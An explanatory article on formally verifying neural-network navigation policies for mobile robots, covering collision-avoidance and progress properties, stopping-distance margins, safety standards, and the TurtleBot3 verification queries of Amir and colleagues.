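# Safety properties for learned robot navigation: collision avoidance and stable output under small input changes

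## Learned navigation controllers and what it means to check one

A learned navigation controller is a neural network that turns a mobile robot's sensor readings into driving commands. A training program adjusts the network's numerical weights until the robot reaches its targets in simulation. Engineers cannot read these weights the way they read code, but they can examine the network through formal verification. An engineer writes a requirement as constraints on the network's inputs and outputs, and a program tries to prove that the requirement holds for every input in a stated range or to find an input that violates it.

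The obvious requirement for a robot is that it never drives into an obstacle. This requirement concerns physical objects such as walls and chair legs, but the network receives a few distances and angles. Much of the difficulty in checking learned controllers comes from this mismatch.

### A small policy

The trained network that maps the robot's current inputs to a command is called a policy. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), Amir, Corsi and colleagues trained policies for the TurtleBot3, a fairly cheap wheeled robot common in research. The task was mapless navigation, in which the robot must drive to a target using only its onboard sensors and the target's relative position.

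The policy has nine inputs. Seven are lidar readings, each the distance to the nearest surface along one laser beam, up to one metre. The beams are 30° apart and cover the half circle in front of the robot. The other two inputs are the angle and distance to the target. The inputs feed into two successive layers of 16 neurons each. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero (a rectified linear unit, or ReLU). Three output neurons score the possible commands (forward, left, right), and the robot carries out the one with the highest score. The network has 483 weights and constants in total. Other policies output commands on a continuous scale. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains such policies for a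 Clearpath Jackal robot.

The weights come from reinforcement learning. The simulated robot drives, receives a numerical reward after each step, and a training algorithm shifts the weights towards behaviour that earns more reward in total. With the values that Amir and colleagues chose, the reward at step t is

rₜ = 3(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) − 0.001,

where dₜ is the distance to the target. Getting closer pays, and the small deduction at each step makes dawdling expensive. Reaching the target adds 1 and a collision subtracts 1. So a collision has a price, and not a very high one: the robot earns as much by getting a third of a distance unit closer to its target. Training of this kind makes collisions rare in the situations that came up during training. It contains no rule against them.

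### What a high success rate leaves open

Amir and colleagues kept only the 780 policies that had succeeded in at least 96% of training runs. Verification found that 752 of them would drive into an obstacle for some sensor readings, even when they could have turned instead. Simulation can miss these failures because it tests few of the possible input combinations. Ten values for each of the nine inputs already make a billion combinations.

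A clean test record is weak evidence that failures are rare. If a policy's true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, a tester can rule out only failure rates that make this chance less than 5%, so any rate up to 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, remains possible. For robot trials, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 13.9%, and 50 such runs with 5.8%. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. These figures assume that the runs are independent and drawn from the conditions the robot will later meet, but the survey warns that robot trials often share a set-up or an operator. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argued that standard tests of reinforcement-learning agents are so inefficient at detecting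 rare catastrophic failures that they can make an agent look safer than it is.

The policy with the best average performance is also not always the one that passes the most safety checks. He et al. counted the time steps that a robot spent too close to an obstacle. Separately, they computed every command the policy could output under bounded sensor noise at many states, and recorded how often all of those commands stayed within set safety margins. The policy with the lowest average count (1.17) passed this second test at 97.4% of the states, while a policy with an average of 1.52 passed at 99.1%. Choosing by average count would therefore have selected the policy with the lower verified share, although the counts varied so much between runs that the difference between 1.17 and 1.52 means little on its own.

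### Properties, queries and counterexamples

A property is a statement that for every input in a given set the output must lie in a permitted set. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y,

where f is the function that the network computes. The set X is the precondition: it fixes which inputs the property speaks about. The condition on the output is the postcondition. An input in X whose output breaks the property is a counterexample.

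Useful sets X and Y are hard to find. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier. Nobody can write down exactly which arrays of pixels show a dog, and with such a definition there would be little need for the network. One can, however, require that a slightly altered picture get the same label. Similarly, "an obstacle is near" has no exact definition in terms of seven distances, but "the central reading is below this value and the readings to its right are above that one" is a precise constraint. For inputs that meet it, the forbidden output is one that gives forward the highest score.

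Verifiers usually check a property by searching for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the precondition but produces a forbidden output. The query encodes the precondition and the forbidden outputs. If a counterexample exists, the query is satisfiable (SAT) and the network violates the property. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT), which proves the property.

Amir and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs and one output. Suppose its output should always stay below 7. The precondition allows every input, and the forbidden outputs are those of at least 7. For the input (0, 2), the network outputs 22, so the query is satisfiable and the property fails. The input (2, 3) is another counterexample. The middle layer computes 20 and −7, ReLU turns the −7 into 0, and the output is 40. Either input alone disproves the property. If the output had been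 5 for both, the property could still have failed for other inputs.

In what follows, the postcondition of a query describes forbidden outputs, and a single reachable forbidden output counts as a violation. Usage in the literature varies. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), by Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, uses the postcondition for forbidden outputs in its definitions and for permitted ones in its navigation example. Under one of its definitions, a violation also requires all reachable outputs to be forbidden, so a policy that hits the wall for half of the inputs would pass.

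A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. Liu and colleagues call a verifier complete if it never answers "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. A sound but incomplete verifier is still useful because its proofs hold, but when it fails to find a proof, the cause may be an imprecise calculation rather than a fault in the network. Rounding also limits soundness in practice, because many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers while the robot's computer rounds at every step. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the organisers tightened their rules for this reason. A counterexample must now meet the input constraints exactly, and one whose output meets the output constraints only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ cannot overturn another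 tool's proof. They acknowledge that verdicts on inputs very close to a boundary still depend on numerical details.

### How a verifier reaches an answer

Exact search exploits the fact that a ReLU neuron has two phases. It is active when its sum is positive and passes through unchanged, and inactive when its output is zero. Once the phase of every neuron is fixed, the network reduces to a single linear formula, and linear programming, a standard and fast technique, can tell whether a forbidden output is possible. But N neurons have up to 2ᴺ combinations of phases, about 4.3 billion for the 32 hidden neurons of the TurtleBot3 policy. An exact verifier therefore splits the problem on one neuron at a time and drops a whole branch as soon as its constraints contradict each other. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, show this on a network with the output

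y = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

where x₁ lies between −1 and 1, x₂ lies between 0 and 1, and outputs of at most −0.5 are forbidden. Split on the first neuron. If it is inactive, x₁ is at most 0, so x₁ − x₂ is at most 0 too, the second neuron is also inactive, and y is 0. That branch is finished. The other branch contains the counterexample (0.3, 0.7), with an output of −0.6. Starting with the second neuron gives a different search. If it is active, x₁ is at least x₂ and so at least 0, which makes the first neuron active too; if it is inactive, the first neuron can still be in either phase. In larger networks, as Swisa and Katz note, the choice of neurons to split on can have a very large effect on how many cases the verifier has to explore.

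Bound propagation avoids splitting into cases by pushing whole ranges of inputs through the network. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes three steps: represent the input ranges as a geometric region, transform that region layer by layer, and read off bounds on the output. For the network of Swisa and Katz, plain intervals give these bounds: 2x₁ lies between −2 and 2, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 2; x₁ − x₂ lies between −2 and 1, so the second neuron's output lies between 0 and 1; and y must therefore lie between −2 and 1. If outputs of 1.5 or more are forbidden, this proves the property in one pass. The pass is inconclusive if outputs of 0.5 or more are forbidden, even though y never exceeds 0. The intervals are too wide because they ignore that the two neurons share an input. The second neuron's output reaches 1 only where the first's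 reaches 2. Splitting on the phases proves the property in this case too. With both neurons active, y equals −x₁ − x₂; with only the first active, it equals −2x₁; and with the first inactive, it is 0, so y is never positive. Current tools combine the two methods. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, propagates linear bounds, which are tighter than intervals, and splits where they do not suffice.

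No known method avoids exponential time in the worst case, and there is good reason to expect that none will. Exact checking of ReLU networks is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found a generally fast algorithm. The proof encodes one of these problems, 3SAT, in a network. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses, each containing three yes-or-no variables or their negations, and solving it means finding values that make every clause true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a few neurons can compute 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 0 if a, b and c are all 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network adds up these values, and its output can equal the number of clauses exactly when some choice of values satisfies them all, so a fast exact verifier could also solve 3SAT quickly. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early exact solver and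 tested it on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, contained a version of this proof. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and closed gaps in it, including one in the part that makes real-valued inputs behave like 0 and 1. They also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. These results concern the worst case, and for policies as small as the TurtleBot3's, queries about one decision usually finish within seconds.

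### One decision or a whole run, safety or liveness

Everything so far concerns a single run of the network. A single-decision property constrains the command for a given set of inputs. A closed-loop property concerns whole trajectories, in which each command moves the robot and so changes the next input. "The robot never collides" is a closed-loop property because it requires that the robot never reach a collision state from any permitted starting state. To check it, a verifier needs the policy and a model of how the robot moves and where the obstacles are, but in mapless navigation that model is not available in advance.

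Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still end in an unsafe state, because small errors accumulate over a long run. Checking each decision separately is therefore not enough, but checking several steps together takes a lot of computation. Each further decision adds another copy of the network to the query, along with constraints that tie one set of readings to the next, since a wall in front of the robot cannot vanish after a turn.

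Properties of trajectories also divide into safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains temporal logic, a formal notation for both that has operators for "always" and "eventually". A recording that ends in a crash is enough to refute a safety property, but no finite recording can refute "the robot eventually reaches the target", because the robot might still get there. A verifier has to show that it never will, for instance by finding a loop that the policy repeats forever.

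The properties that researchers check for navigation policies fall mostly into three families. Collision avoidance is a safety property of whole runs, though researchers often check only single decisions instead. Progress to the target is a liveness property. Output stability requires that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output, and a verifier can test it on single decisions without a model of the surroundings. Unlike the other two, output stability is defined without reference to obstacles or targets, so a policy can satisfy it and still steer into a wall.

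## What "never drive into an obstacle" means for a moving robot

"Never drive into an obstacle" has an exact meaning as long as only the robot moves. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, study a robot that a neural network steers by lidar through a flat workspace with known polygonal obstacles. They call a trajectory safe if

ζ(x(t)) ∉ Oᵢ for every obstacle Oᵢ and every time step t,

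where x(t) is the robot's state at step t and ζ(x(t)) is its position. The edge of the workspace counts as an obstacle too. The verifier's task is to find the starting states whose trajectories are safe.

This definition treats the robot as a point, which is fine if the engineer first enlarges every obstacle by the robot's shape. It also covers only the robot's positions at separate time steps. At 1 m/s and five steps per second, the robot moves 20 cm between steps, so it could pass through a thin panel without violating the definition. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) accounts for the motion between steps with a hybrid model, which combines a controller that makes decisions at separate moments with differential equations for the motion in between.

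### When obstacles move

No controller can guarantee that a robot never comes into contact with a person, because a person can walk into a parked robot and no command would prevent it. Mitsch and colleagues therefore require the robot to avoid the collisions for which it would be to blame. They let obstacles move in any way up to a known maximum speed V, which is a much weaker assumption than that everyone else behaves sensibly. They develop four versions of this requirement.

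| Definition | What the robot guarantees | What it assumes about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never touches a stationary obstacle | They never move |
| Passive safety | It touches nothing while it is driving | They never exceed the speed V |
| Passive friendly safety | Passive safety, and once it has stopped, obstacles still have room to stop | They also have a known maximum reaction time and a known minimum braking power |
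| Passive orientation safety | While driving, it touches nothing that it could see when it chose its current curve, and it stays inside the region it could see | They never exceed V, and those out of sight keep clear of the robot |

Passive safety means that whenever a robot's speed is not zero, its distance to every obstacle is positive. It requires nothing of a robot at rest, because a stopped robot adds no speed of its own to an impact. If everything that moves obeyed the same rule, there would be no collisions.

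Passive safety still allows the robot to stop in a dangerous place. For example, it can roll out from behind a shelf and stop two metres in front of a forklift that needs four metres to brake. Passive friendly safety forbids this by requiring the robot to leave the obstacle at least one way to stop without contact. If the forklift driver has room to brake and does not, the robot still counts as safe. This property is harder to prove because the proof must show that every choice open to the robot is safe and that the obstacle also has a safe choice.

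Passive orientation safety is meant for robots that cannot see all around them. The seven lidar beams of the TurtleBot3 policy cover only the half circle in front, so the policy cannot react to someone who comes up from behind. Even with full vision, a robot under plain passive safety may have to stop when a person is close behind it, although driving away would be better. The orientation version makes the robot responsible only for what it can see. But the robot must always be able to stop inside the region it currently sees, since something may be standing just beyond the edge. Mitsch and colleagues regard this version as suited to structured spaces such as roads with lanes, where others can easily tell where a vehicle is heading and what it can see.

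### How much room the robot needs

Each of these definitions leads to a minimum distance. Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall with speed v. Up to ε seconds may pass before its controller makes the next decision, and in that time the robot covers vε. Then it brakes with a constant deceleration b. Its speed falls to zero in v/b seconds, and since its average speed while braking is v/2, it covers another v²/(2b). Its distance to the wall must therefore exceed

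vε + v²/(2b).

At 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 s and braking of 1 m/s², the robot needs 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 m to stop. At 2 m/s it needs 2.4 m, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

If the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at V = 1.5 m/s instead of a wall, the margin rises to 2.5 m. The robot takes ε + v/b = 1.2 s to stop, and the person covers 1.8 m of that margin in the meantime. Better brakes shorten both the robot's path and the time the person has to approach, so braking at 2 m/s² reduces the margin to 1.5 m.

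These figures assume that the robot holds its speed until it brakes. The condition that Mitsch and colleagues prove also allows for a robot that accelerates at a rate A during the reaction time:

‖pᵣ − pₒ‖ > v²/(2b) + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V)),

where pᵣ and pₒ are the positions of the robot and the obstacle. With A = 0 the right-hand side is the 2.5 m just computed, and with A = 1 m/s² it is about 3.0 m. The same condition can be solved for the speed. For a robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and decides every 0.05 s, Mitsch and colleagues calculate that it may pass through a doorway, with the frame 25 cm away, at 0.61 m/s if nothing else moves. If obstacles may move at 1 m/s, the limit drops to 0.12 m/s.

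Sensor range limits speed in a similar way. The TurtleBot3 policy's sensor readings stop at one metre. A robot with that range and the reaction time and brakes of the first example could drive at about 1.2 m/s among fixed obstacles, but at only 0.37 m/s if people might approach at 1.5 m/s.

Passive friendly safety also requires the robot to leave enough room for the obstacle to react and brake. This adds τV + V²/(2bₒ) to the distance, where τ is the obstacle's reaction time and bₒ is its braking deceleration. If a person needs half a second to react and then slows down at 1.5 m/s², the extra room is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 m, for a total of 4 m.

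For passive orientation safety, the 2.5 m applies only to obstacles the robot can see, but the curve of the robot's path also matters. On a circle of radius r, a robot that sees an angle γ (in radians) leaves its original field of view after driving γr. A robot that sees a half circle and turns with a radius of 20 cm does so after 0.63 m. At 1 m/s it needs 0.7 m to stop, so it is not allowed to take that turn at that speed.

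### Why the margin is enough for a run of any length

The proof uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that no later step can make false. For stationary obstacles, the invariant is that the distance to every obstacle exceeds the current braking distance, v²/(2b). The robot starts at rest, so the invariant holds at the start as long as the robot is not already touching something. While the robot brakes, every centimetre it drives shortens its remaining braking distance by a centimetre, so the invariant stays true. The controller may do something other than brake only if the larger margin holds, and that margin keeps the invariant true even after ε seconds of full acceleration. The invariant therefore holds after any number of decisions, so the proof does not need to check every possible run separately.

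Mitsch and colleagues checked these arguments with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. Speed, braking power and reaction time stay as symbols, so one proof covers every robot that fits the model. The proofs also cover any controller that respects the margin, however it chooses among the permitted commands, so they are relevant to learned controllers.

The condition is conservative because it measures distance along two fixed axes and ignores where the chosen curve leads. Mitsch and colleagues give the example of a robot that drives at 4 m/s, with a reaction time of one second, around a circle with a circumference of 2 m. The robot completes two laps between decisions and never gets farther than about 0.64 m from where it started, but the simple condition still requires 4 m of clearance for that second. They also prove a refined version that compares the obstacle's position with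 the circle.

### Errors in measured distance, speed and braking

The margins so far assume that the robot measures distance exactly. If the measurement can be wrong by up to Δ, the obstacle may be Δ closer than it appears, so the measured distance must exceed the margin plus Δ. With an error of up to 10 cm, the robot in the first example needs a measured distance of more than 0.8 m for the wall and 2.6 m for the person. Mitsch and colleagues prove this for errors in the robot's own position, which affect the distance in the same way.

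An error in speed increases the margin more, because speed appears in the formula several times, once squared. If the speedometer can read 0.1 m/s too low, the robot has to plan for 1.1 m/s, which raises the margin for the approaching person from 2.5 m to about 2.8 m. A slippery floor has a larger effect. At half the braking power, the robot takes 2.2 s to stop and the margin becomes 4.5 m.

All of these are hard bounds. The proof covers every value within them and none outside, regardless of likelihood. If the sensor stays within the chosen Δ only 99% of the time, the result is a probability of safety rather than a guarantee. The same applies to V. A person running at 4 m/s covers 4.8 m while the robot stops, so a robot that left 2.5 m can still be moving when they meet. Mitsch and colleagues therefore pair their proofs with monitors that compare the real robot and its surroundings with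 the model during operation and trigger a fail-safe action, such as stopping, when the two diverge. A monitor limits the damage from a wrong assumption but cannot restore the guarantee, because the robot may stop too late.

### States from which no manoeuvre helps

The invariant also shows why it is not enough to check whether the robot is touching anything now. Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states* defines an inevitable collision state as one from which the robot eventually hits an obstacle, whatever trajectory it follows. The definition accounts for how both the robot and the obstacles move. LaValle's *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall two metres away, which it will hit in about 0.07 s. At low speeds the set of such states is hardly larger than the obstacles themselves, but it grows dramatically as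 speed increases.

A safe robot must therefore stay out of inevitable collision states as well as out of the obstacles. Being inside the stopping margin is less serious, because it means only that braking alone can't prevent a collision, whereas in an inevitable collision state no combination of manoeuvres can. In the running example, a robot moving at 1 m/s can no longer stop in time when it is 40 cm from a narrow post, but it may still be able to steer past.

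Avoiding inevitable collision states is the better requirement in principle, because it forbids exactly the states from which no manoeuvre can prevent a collision. It is hard to use because it requires working out the consequences of every possible manoeuvre over unlimited time, and with moving obstacles, those consequences depend on a future the robot does not know. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* notes that most approximations are either overly conservative or fail to give proper guarantees. Its own method achieves safety for unlimited time in two special cases, but the paper cautions that this is not possible in general.

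In a crowd, where anyone nearby might step in any direction, many states could make a collision unavoidable. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues argue in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that a robot avoiding all of these states would have to stop and wait far too often. They replace the yes-or-no test with an estimated probability of collision, and the planner accepts states up to a chosen limit. That may be the only workable choice in a busy station hall, but it no longer guarantees that the robot will never drive into someone.

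A robot that never moves satisfies passive safety, which is one reason to check progress as well. Mitsch and colleagues prove, for example, that their robot can get across an intersection while another vehicle crosses its path. They have to assume that the other vehicle never drops below a minimum speed, since otherwise it could park in the middle for good. Their proof of passive safety doesn't need a minimum speed. It shows that the robot won't drive into an obstacle that stays below V, even if the obstacle delays it forever.

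### What standards and machinery law require

Industrial rules address the same problem with requirements for equipment, distances and reliability. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers driverless trucks, including autonomous mobile robots, in *Industrial trucks* (2023), the second edition of the standard usually cited as ISO 3691-4. A revision seems to be under way. In June, the British standards body BSI published *BS EN ISO 3691-4 Industrial trucks* (2026) with the code "DC", which normally marks a draft for public comment.

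ISO 3691-4 combines all three kinds of requirement. Its behaviour requirements cover detecting people in the truck's path and testing that detection. The path is the whole area that the truck and its load sweep. Permitted devices include a "virtual bumper", a contactless sensor whose signal can make the truck stop, slow down or change course. For distance, the standard specifies clearances and defines escape routes, the space a person needs to get away from a hazard. This resembles passive friendly safety, except that the building's layout provides the room. For reliability, the standard uses performance levels, which rate how dependably the safety-related parts of a control system work.

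ISO 3691-4 also depends on control over the surroundings. It has binding rules for preparing the zones where trucks operate. It distinguishes closed-off zones from public ones, which are open to people without any training or instruction, and it does not cover trucks intended for public zones. For those trucks, ISO refers readers to ISO 13482:2014, a standard for personal care robots. ISO 3691-4 alone is therefore not enough for a delivery robot in a shopping centre, even if the robot is mechanically identical to one in a warehouse.

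A third standard is ISO 13855. Its current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), governs where to place safeguards such as detection zones in relation to an approaching human body. The previous edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), calculates a minimum distance from human approach speeds, so that nobody can reach the hazard before the machine has stopped. This is the same reasoning that added 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 m for the walking person above, and it depends on the same kind of assumption. A draft of the new edition, published by ISO (2022), excludes running, jumping and falling, and applies to people aged 14 and over.

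The allowance for measurement error also has a counterpart. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes a supplement to the safety distance for sensors that monitor a three-dimensional zone. The supplement is needed because a hand or arm may have to enter the zone partly or completely before such a sensor detects it reliably.

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Like the directive, it sets essential safety requirements, and figures such as minimum distances are mostly in the standards.

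### From a distance to a condition on each command

The stopping margin depends on positions and speeds, whereas a network verifier needs a condition on the network's inputs and outputs. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, show how to get from one to the other with a deliberately simple car. The car is at position p on a line and must always keep p > 0. Its controller sets the velocity v directly and runs at least once every T seconds. Before the next decision, the car can move by at most Tv, so it stays on the safe side if p + Tv > 0. The requirement for the network is then

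p > 0 ⇒ p + Tv > 0,

where p is the input and v the output. With T = 0.2 s and the car at 0.1 m, for instance, any velocity above −0.5 m/s is acceptable. This is a single-decision property, and proving it for the network proves that the car stays safe on a run of any length, because each decision leaves it in a position from which the same argument applies.

This works because, in the model, the car moves exactly as commanded and T is a true upper limit. Prebet and colleagues then consider a more realistic case, a neural controller for a car on a single motorway lane with another car ahead or behind. They assume limits on how fast both cars can go and how hard they can brake, and that neither reverses. They found that the simulator supplied for training did not match the written specification of the task. They tried to repair the mismatch, but verification still revealed many unsafe decisions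 by the trained networks.

The toy car's network also receives the car's distance from the forbidden region, which is the one quantity that matters. The TurtleBot3 policy's nine inputs include neither the robot's speed nor the speed of anything around it. A wall 90 cm ahead and a person 90 cm ahead who is walking towards the robot can produce identical readings, and the policy then gives the same command for both. At 1 m/s, with the brakes of the running example, 90 cm is enough for the wall and far too little for the person. A constraint on the readings alone cannot distinguish these cases, so it has to use a distance fixed beforehand, such as the 185 mm threshold of Amir and colleagues. That number already includes any assumptions about speed, braking and moving obstacles.

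## Collision and progress written as constraints on sensor readings

The 185 mm threshold comes from a 2023 conference paper by Amir and colleagues on the TurtleBot3. For one kind of policy, they worked through the whole translation from a requirement about obstacles to constraints that a verifier can check. They knew of no earlier work that had used off-the-shelf verifiers to find both unsafe and inefficient controllers for a real navigating robot. Later studies have changed the queries in several ways.

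The robot and its policy were partly designed with verification in mind. A TurtleBot3 normally accepts any speed and turning rate within its limits, but here it has only three moves: drive 5 cm forward, turn 30° left on the spot, or turn 30° right on the spot. An earlier study of the task used 64 neurons per layer and five outputs. Amir and colleagues reduced these to 16 and three, which made verification faster, and report similar performance.

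### A pattern from aircraft collision avoidance

The form of the queries goes back to *Reluplex*, which was tested on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu originally used a lookup table of more than 2 GB, and engineers explored replacing it with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The options are a weak or strong turn to either side and "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed.

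One of the ten properties concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In that case "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The precondition is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960,

where ρ is the distance in feet, θ is the direction of the intruder in radians, ψ is its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds are in feet per second. A value of ψ close to π means that the two aircraft are flying in opposite directions. Each constraint limits a single input to an interval, so the precondition is a box in the space of inputs. The postcondition compares output scores. The verifier proved this property for all 42 networks to which it applied, in a total of just under eight hours.

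The TurtleBot3 queries combine the same two elements, a box of inputs and a comparison of scores. But properties for the ACAS Xu networks can also specify that the intruder is approaching, because those networks' inputs include both aircraft's speeds and the intruder's heading.

### The forward-collision query

Left and right turns leave the robot where it is, so only the forward command can drive it into something. The policy must not select forward when an obstacle is close in front and the robot has room to turn. Let x₀ to x₆ be the lidar readings from left to right, x₇ the angle to the target and x₈ the distance to it, and let y₀, y₁ and y₂ be the scores for forward, left and right. The inputs are scaled between 0 and 1, and since the lidar range is one metre, a reading of 0.185 means 18.5 cm. Amir and colleagues describe a violation as follows.

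| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x₃ ∈ [0.135, 0.185] | An obstacle is close, straight ahead |
| x₀, x₁, x₂, x₄, x₅, x₆ ∈ [0.2, 1] | There is room in the other six directions |
| x₇ ∈ [0, 1] | The target may lie in any direction |
| x₈ ∈ [0.2, 1] | The robot has not yet reached the target |
| y₀ > y₁ and y₀ > y₂ | Forward has the highest score |

The numbers come from the robot's dimensions and the length of its step. The lidar sits at the centre of the robot, so the robot's body keeps obstacles some distance away from it, and Amir and colleagues set the smallest possible reading at 0.135. The robot measures 138 by 178 mm, so its corners are about 113 mm from the centre. If obstacles are at least 135 mm from the centre, the robot can turn on the spot with about 2 cm to spare.

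The upper limit, 0.185, is the smallest reading from which the robot can step forward and still have room to turn. It equals the 0.135 explained above plus one step of 0.05. Suppose the reading is 0.15 and the policy selects forward. After that step, the obstacle is 10 cm from the robot's centre. Turning can then make a corner of the robot hit the obstacle, another step forward hits it, and there is no reverse command. This is why the appendix says that a violation leads to a collision within two steps, although the main text says the collision happens at the next step.

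The lower limit of 0.2 on the other six readings guarantees enough space for every action. Without it, the verifier could return a counterexample in which obstacles surround the robot. Moving forward would then be no worse than any other action, so choosing it would not show a fault in the policy. The angle to the target is unrestricted because the policy should avoid the obstacle wherever the target is, even when the target is directly behind the obstacle and the training reward for getting closer favours driving forward. The minimum target distance excludes trivial cases in which the robot is one step from its goal.

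Two further queries move the short reading to x₂ or x₄, the beams 30° to the left and right of the front beam. An obstacle 15 cm away on one of these beams is 7.5 cm to the side of the robot's centre line. The robot's body extends 8.9 cm to each side, so it hits the obstacle if it keeps driving. Each of the three queries allows only one short reading. None of them covers a flat wall 15 cm straight ahead, which shortens three readings because the neighbouring beams meet it at about 17 cm.

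The queries that Amir and colleagues ran were also weaker than they appear in the table. The researchers counted a violation only if the score for driving forward beat every other score by a set margin, which was 0.042 for policies from one training algorithm, 1.904 for the second and 4.821 for the third. The margins were meant to make the comparison between algorithms fair, since the algorithms produce scores on different scales. For each algorithm, the researchers recorded the gap between the best and second-best score in about 4,000 ordinary decisions and chose a margin larger than 75% of these gaps. But the robot carries out the highest-scoring command even if the gap is small. The violation counts are therefore lower limits, and an UNSAT answer rules out only decisions to drive forward that meet the margin.

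### Why progress needs its own check

A policy that never selects the forward action satisfies all three collision properties. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025), a study of safety layers for the same robot, notes that policies trained under strict safety constraints typically prefer actions that keep the robot still.

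Ideally, the robot would be required to reach its target eventually, but this is hard to write down without a map. Amir and colleagues check the weaker requirement that the robot does not turn on the spot forever. The policy is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same command. If a sequence of turns brings the robot back to an earlier input, it will repeat that sequence endlessly. A query about a few steps can therefore establish that the robot never reaches its target.

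Such a query has to connect each set of readings to the next. Amir and colleagues do this by making the turning angle equal to the angle between neighbouring beams. Suppose the readings from left to right are

l₁, l₂, l₃, l₄, l₅, l₆, l₇.

After a right turn of 30°, each beam points where its right-hand neighbour pointed before, and the readings are

l₂, l₃, l₄, l₅, l₆, l₇, l₈.

An obstacle that was straight ahead is now on the beam 30° to the left, at the same distance. Only l₈ is new. The angle to the target changes by a twelfth of a full circle, and the distance to it stays the same. They call this a sliding window. (The formula in their appendix equates neighbouring readings within the same step, which would make all seven equal. This looks like a misprint, and the description here follows the main text.)

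The query for an alternating loop has two steps. A right turn has the highest score for the first set of readings, and a left turn has the highest score for the second. The left turn restores the robot's original heading and input, so it turns right again and the cycle repeats forever. Two unconnected runs of the network would have 18 free inputs, but the sliding window reduces these to ten: eight lidar distances, one angle and one target distance. Amir and colleagues show a simulated robot caught in such a loop. When they added an obstacle 30° to its left, the input changed and the robot reached the target.

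The other two loop queries describe a full turn, in which the policy selects left (or right) twelve times in a row. Twelve turns of 30° make 360°, so the robot ends up where it began. The beams point in only twelve directions during the turn, and the sliding window reduces 108 inputs to 14. But the query contains twelve copies of the network, so it has 384 hidden neurons instead of 32.

A robot that stays in place can loop only in these two ways. As long as nothing around it moves, its input depends only on which of twelve headings it has. If a left turn ever follows a right turn, the robot is back at a heading where the policy selects right, and it alternates from then on. If it always turns the same way, it completes a full circle. A longer pattern such as right, right, left, left is impossible because the policy would have to give two different commands at the same heading.

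In all the loop queries, every lidar reading is at least 0.2, so the robot always has room to drive forward and its turning serves no purpose. The queries do not cover loops that include driving, such as circling a pillar forever, because after a step forward most of the new readings cannot be computed from the old ones without a map.

The claim that a loop lasts forever also assumes that the policy is deterministic. Two of the three training algorithms produce policies that choose commands at random, with probabilities that depend on the input, but Amir and colleagues treated these policies as deterministic after training. A policy that still chose at random could leave a loop by chance, so their method would show only that the loop may happen.

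### Searching for over-caution

A policy can pass all six checks and still keep much farther from obstacles than necessary. Amir and colleagues measure this by finding the shortest distance to an obstacle straight ahead at which the policy can still select forward. They set the other readings so that the robot can safely drive on, limit the front reading to a chosen distance, and have the verifier search for an input that makes the policy select forward. In this query, a satisfiable answer is the desirable one. They raise the limit if no such input exists and lower it if one does. A binary search between 0.18 m and 1 m finds the shortest distance to the nearest centimetre in about seven queries. The inverse of this distance is the policy's "bravery" score.

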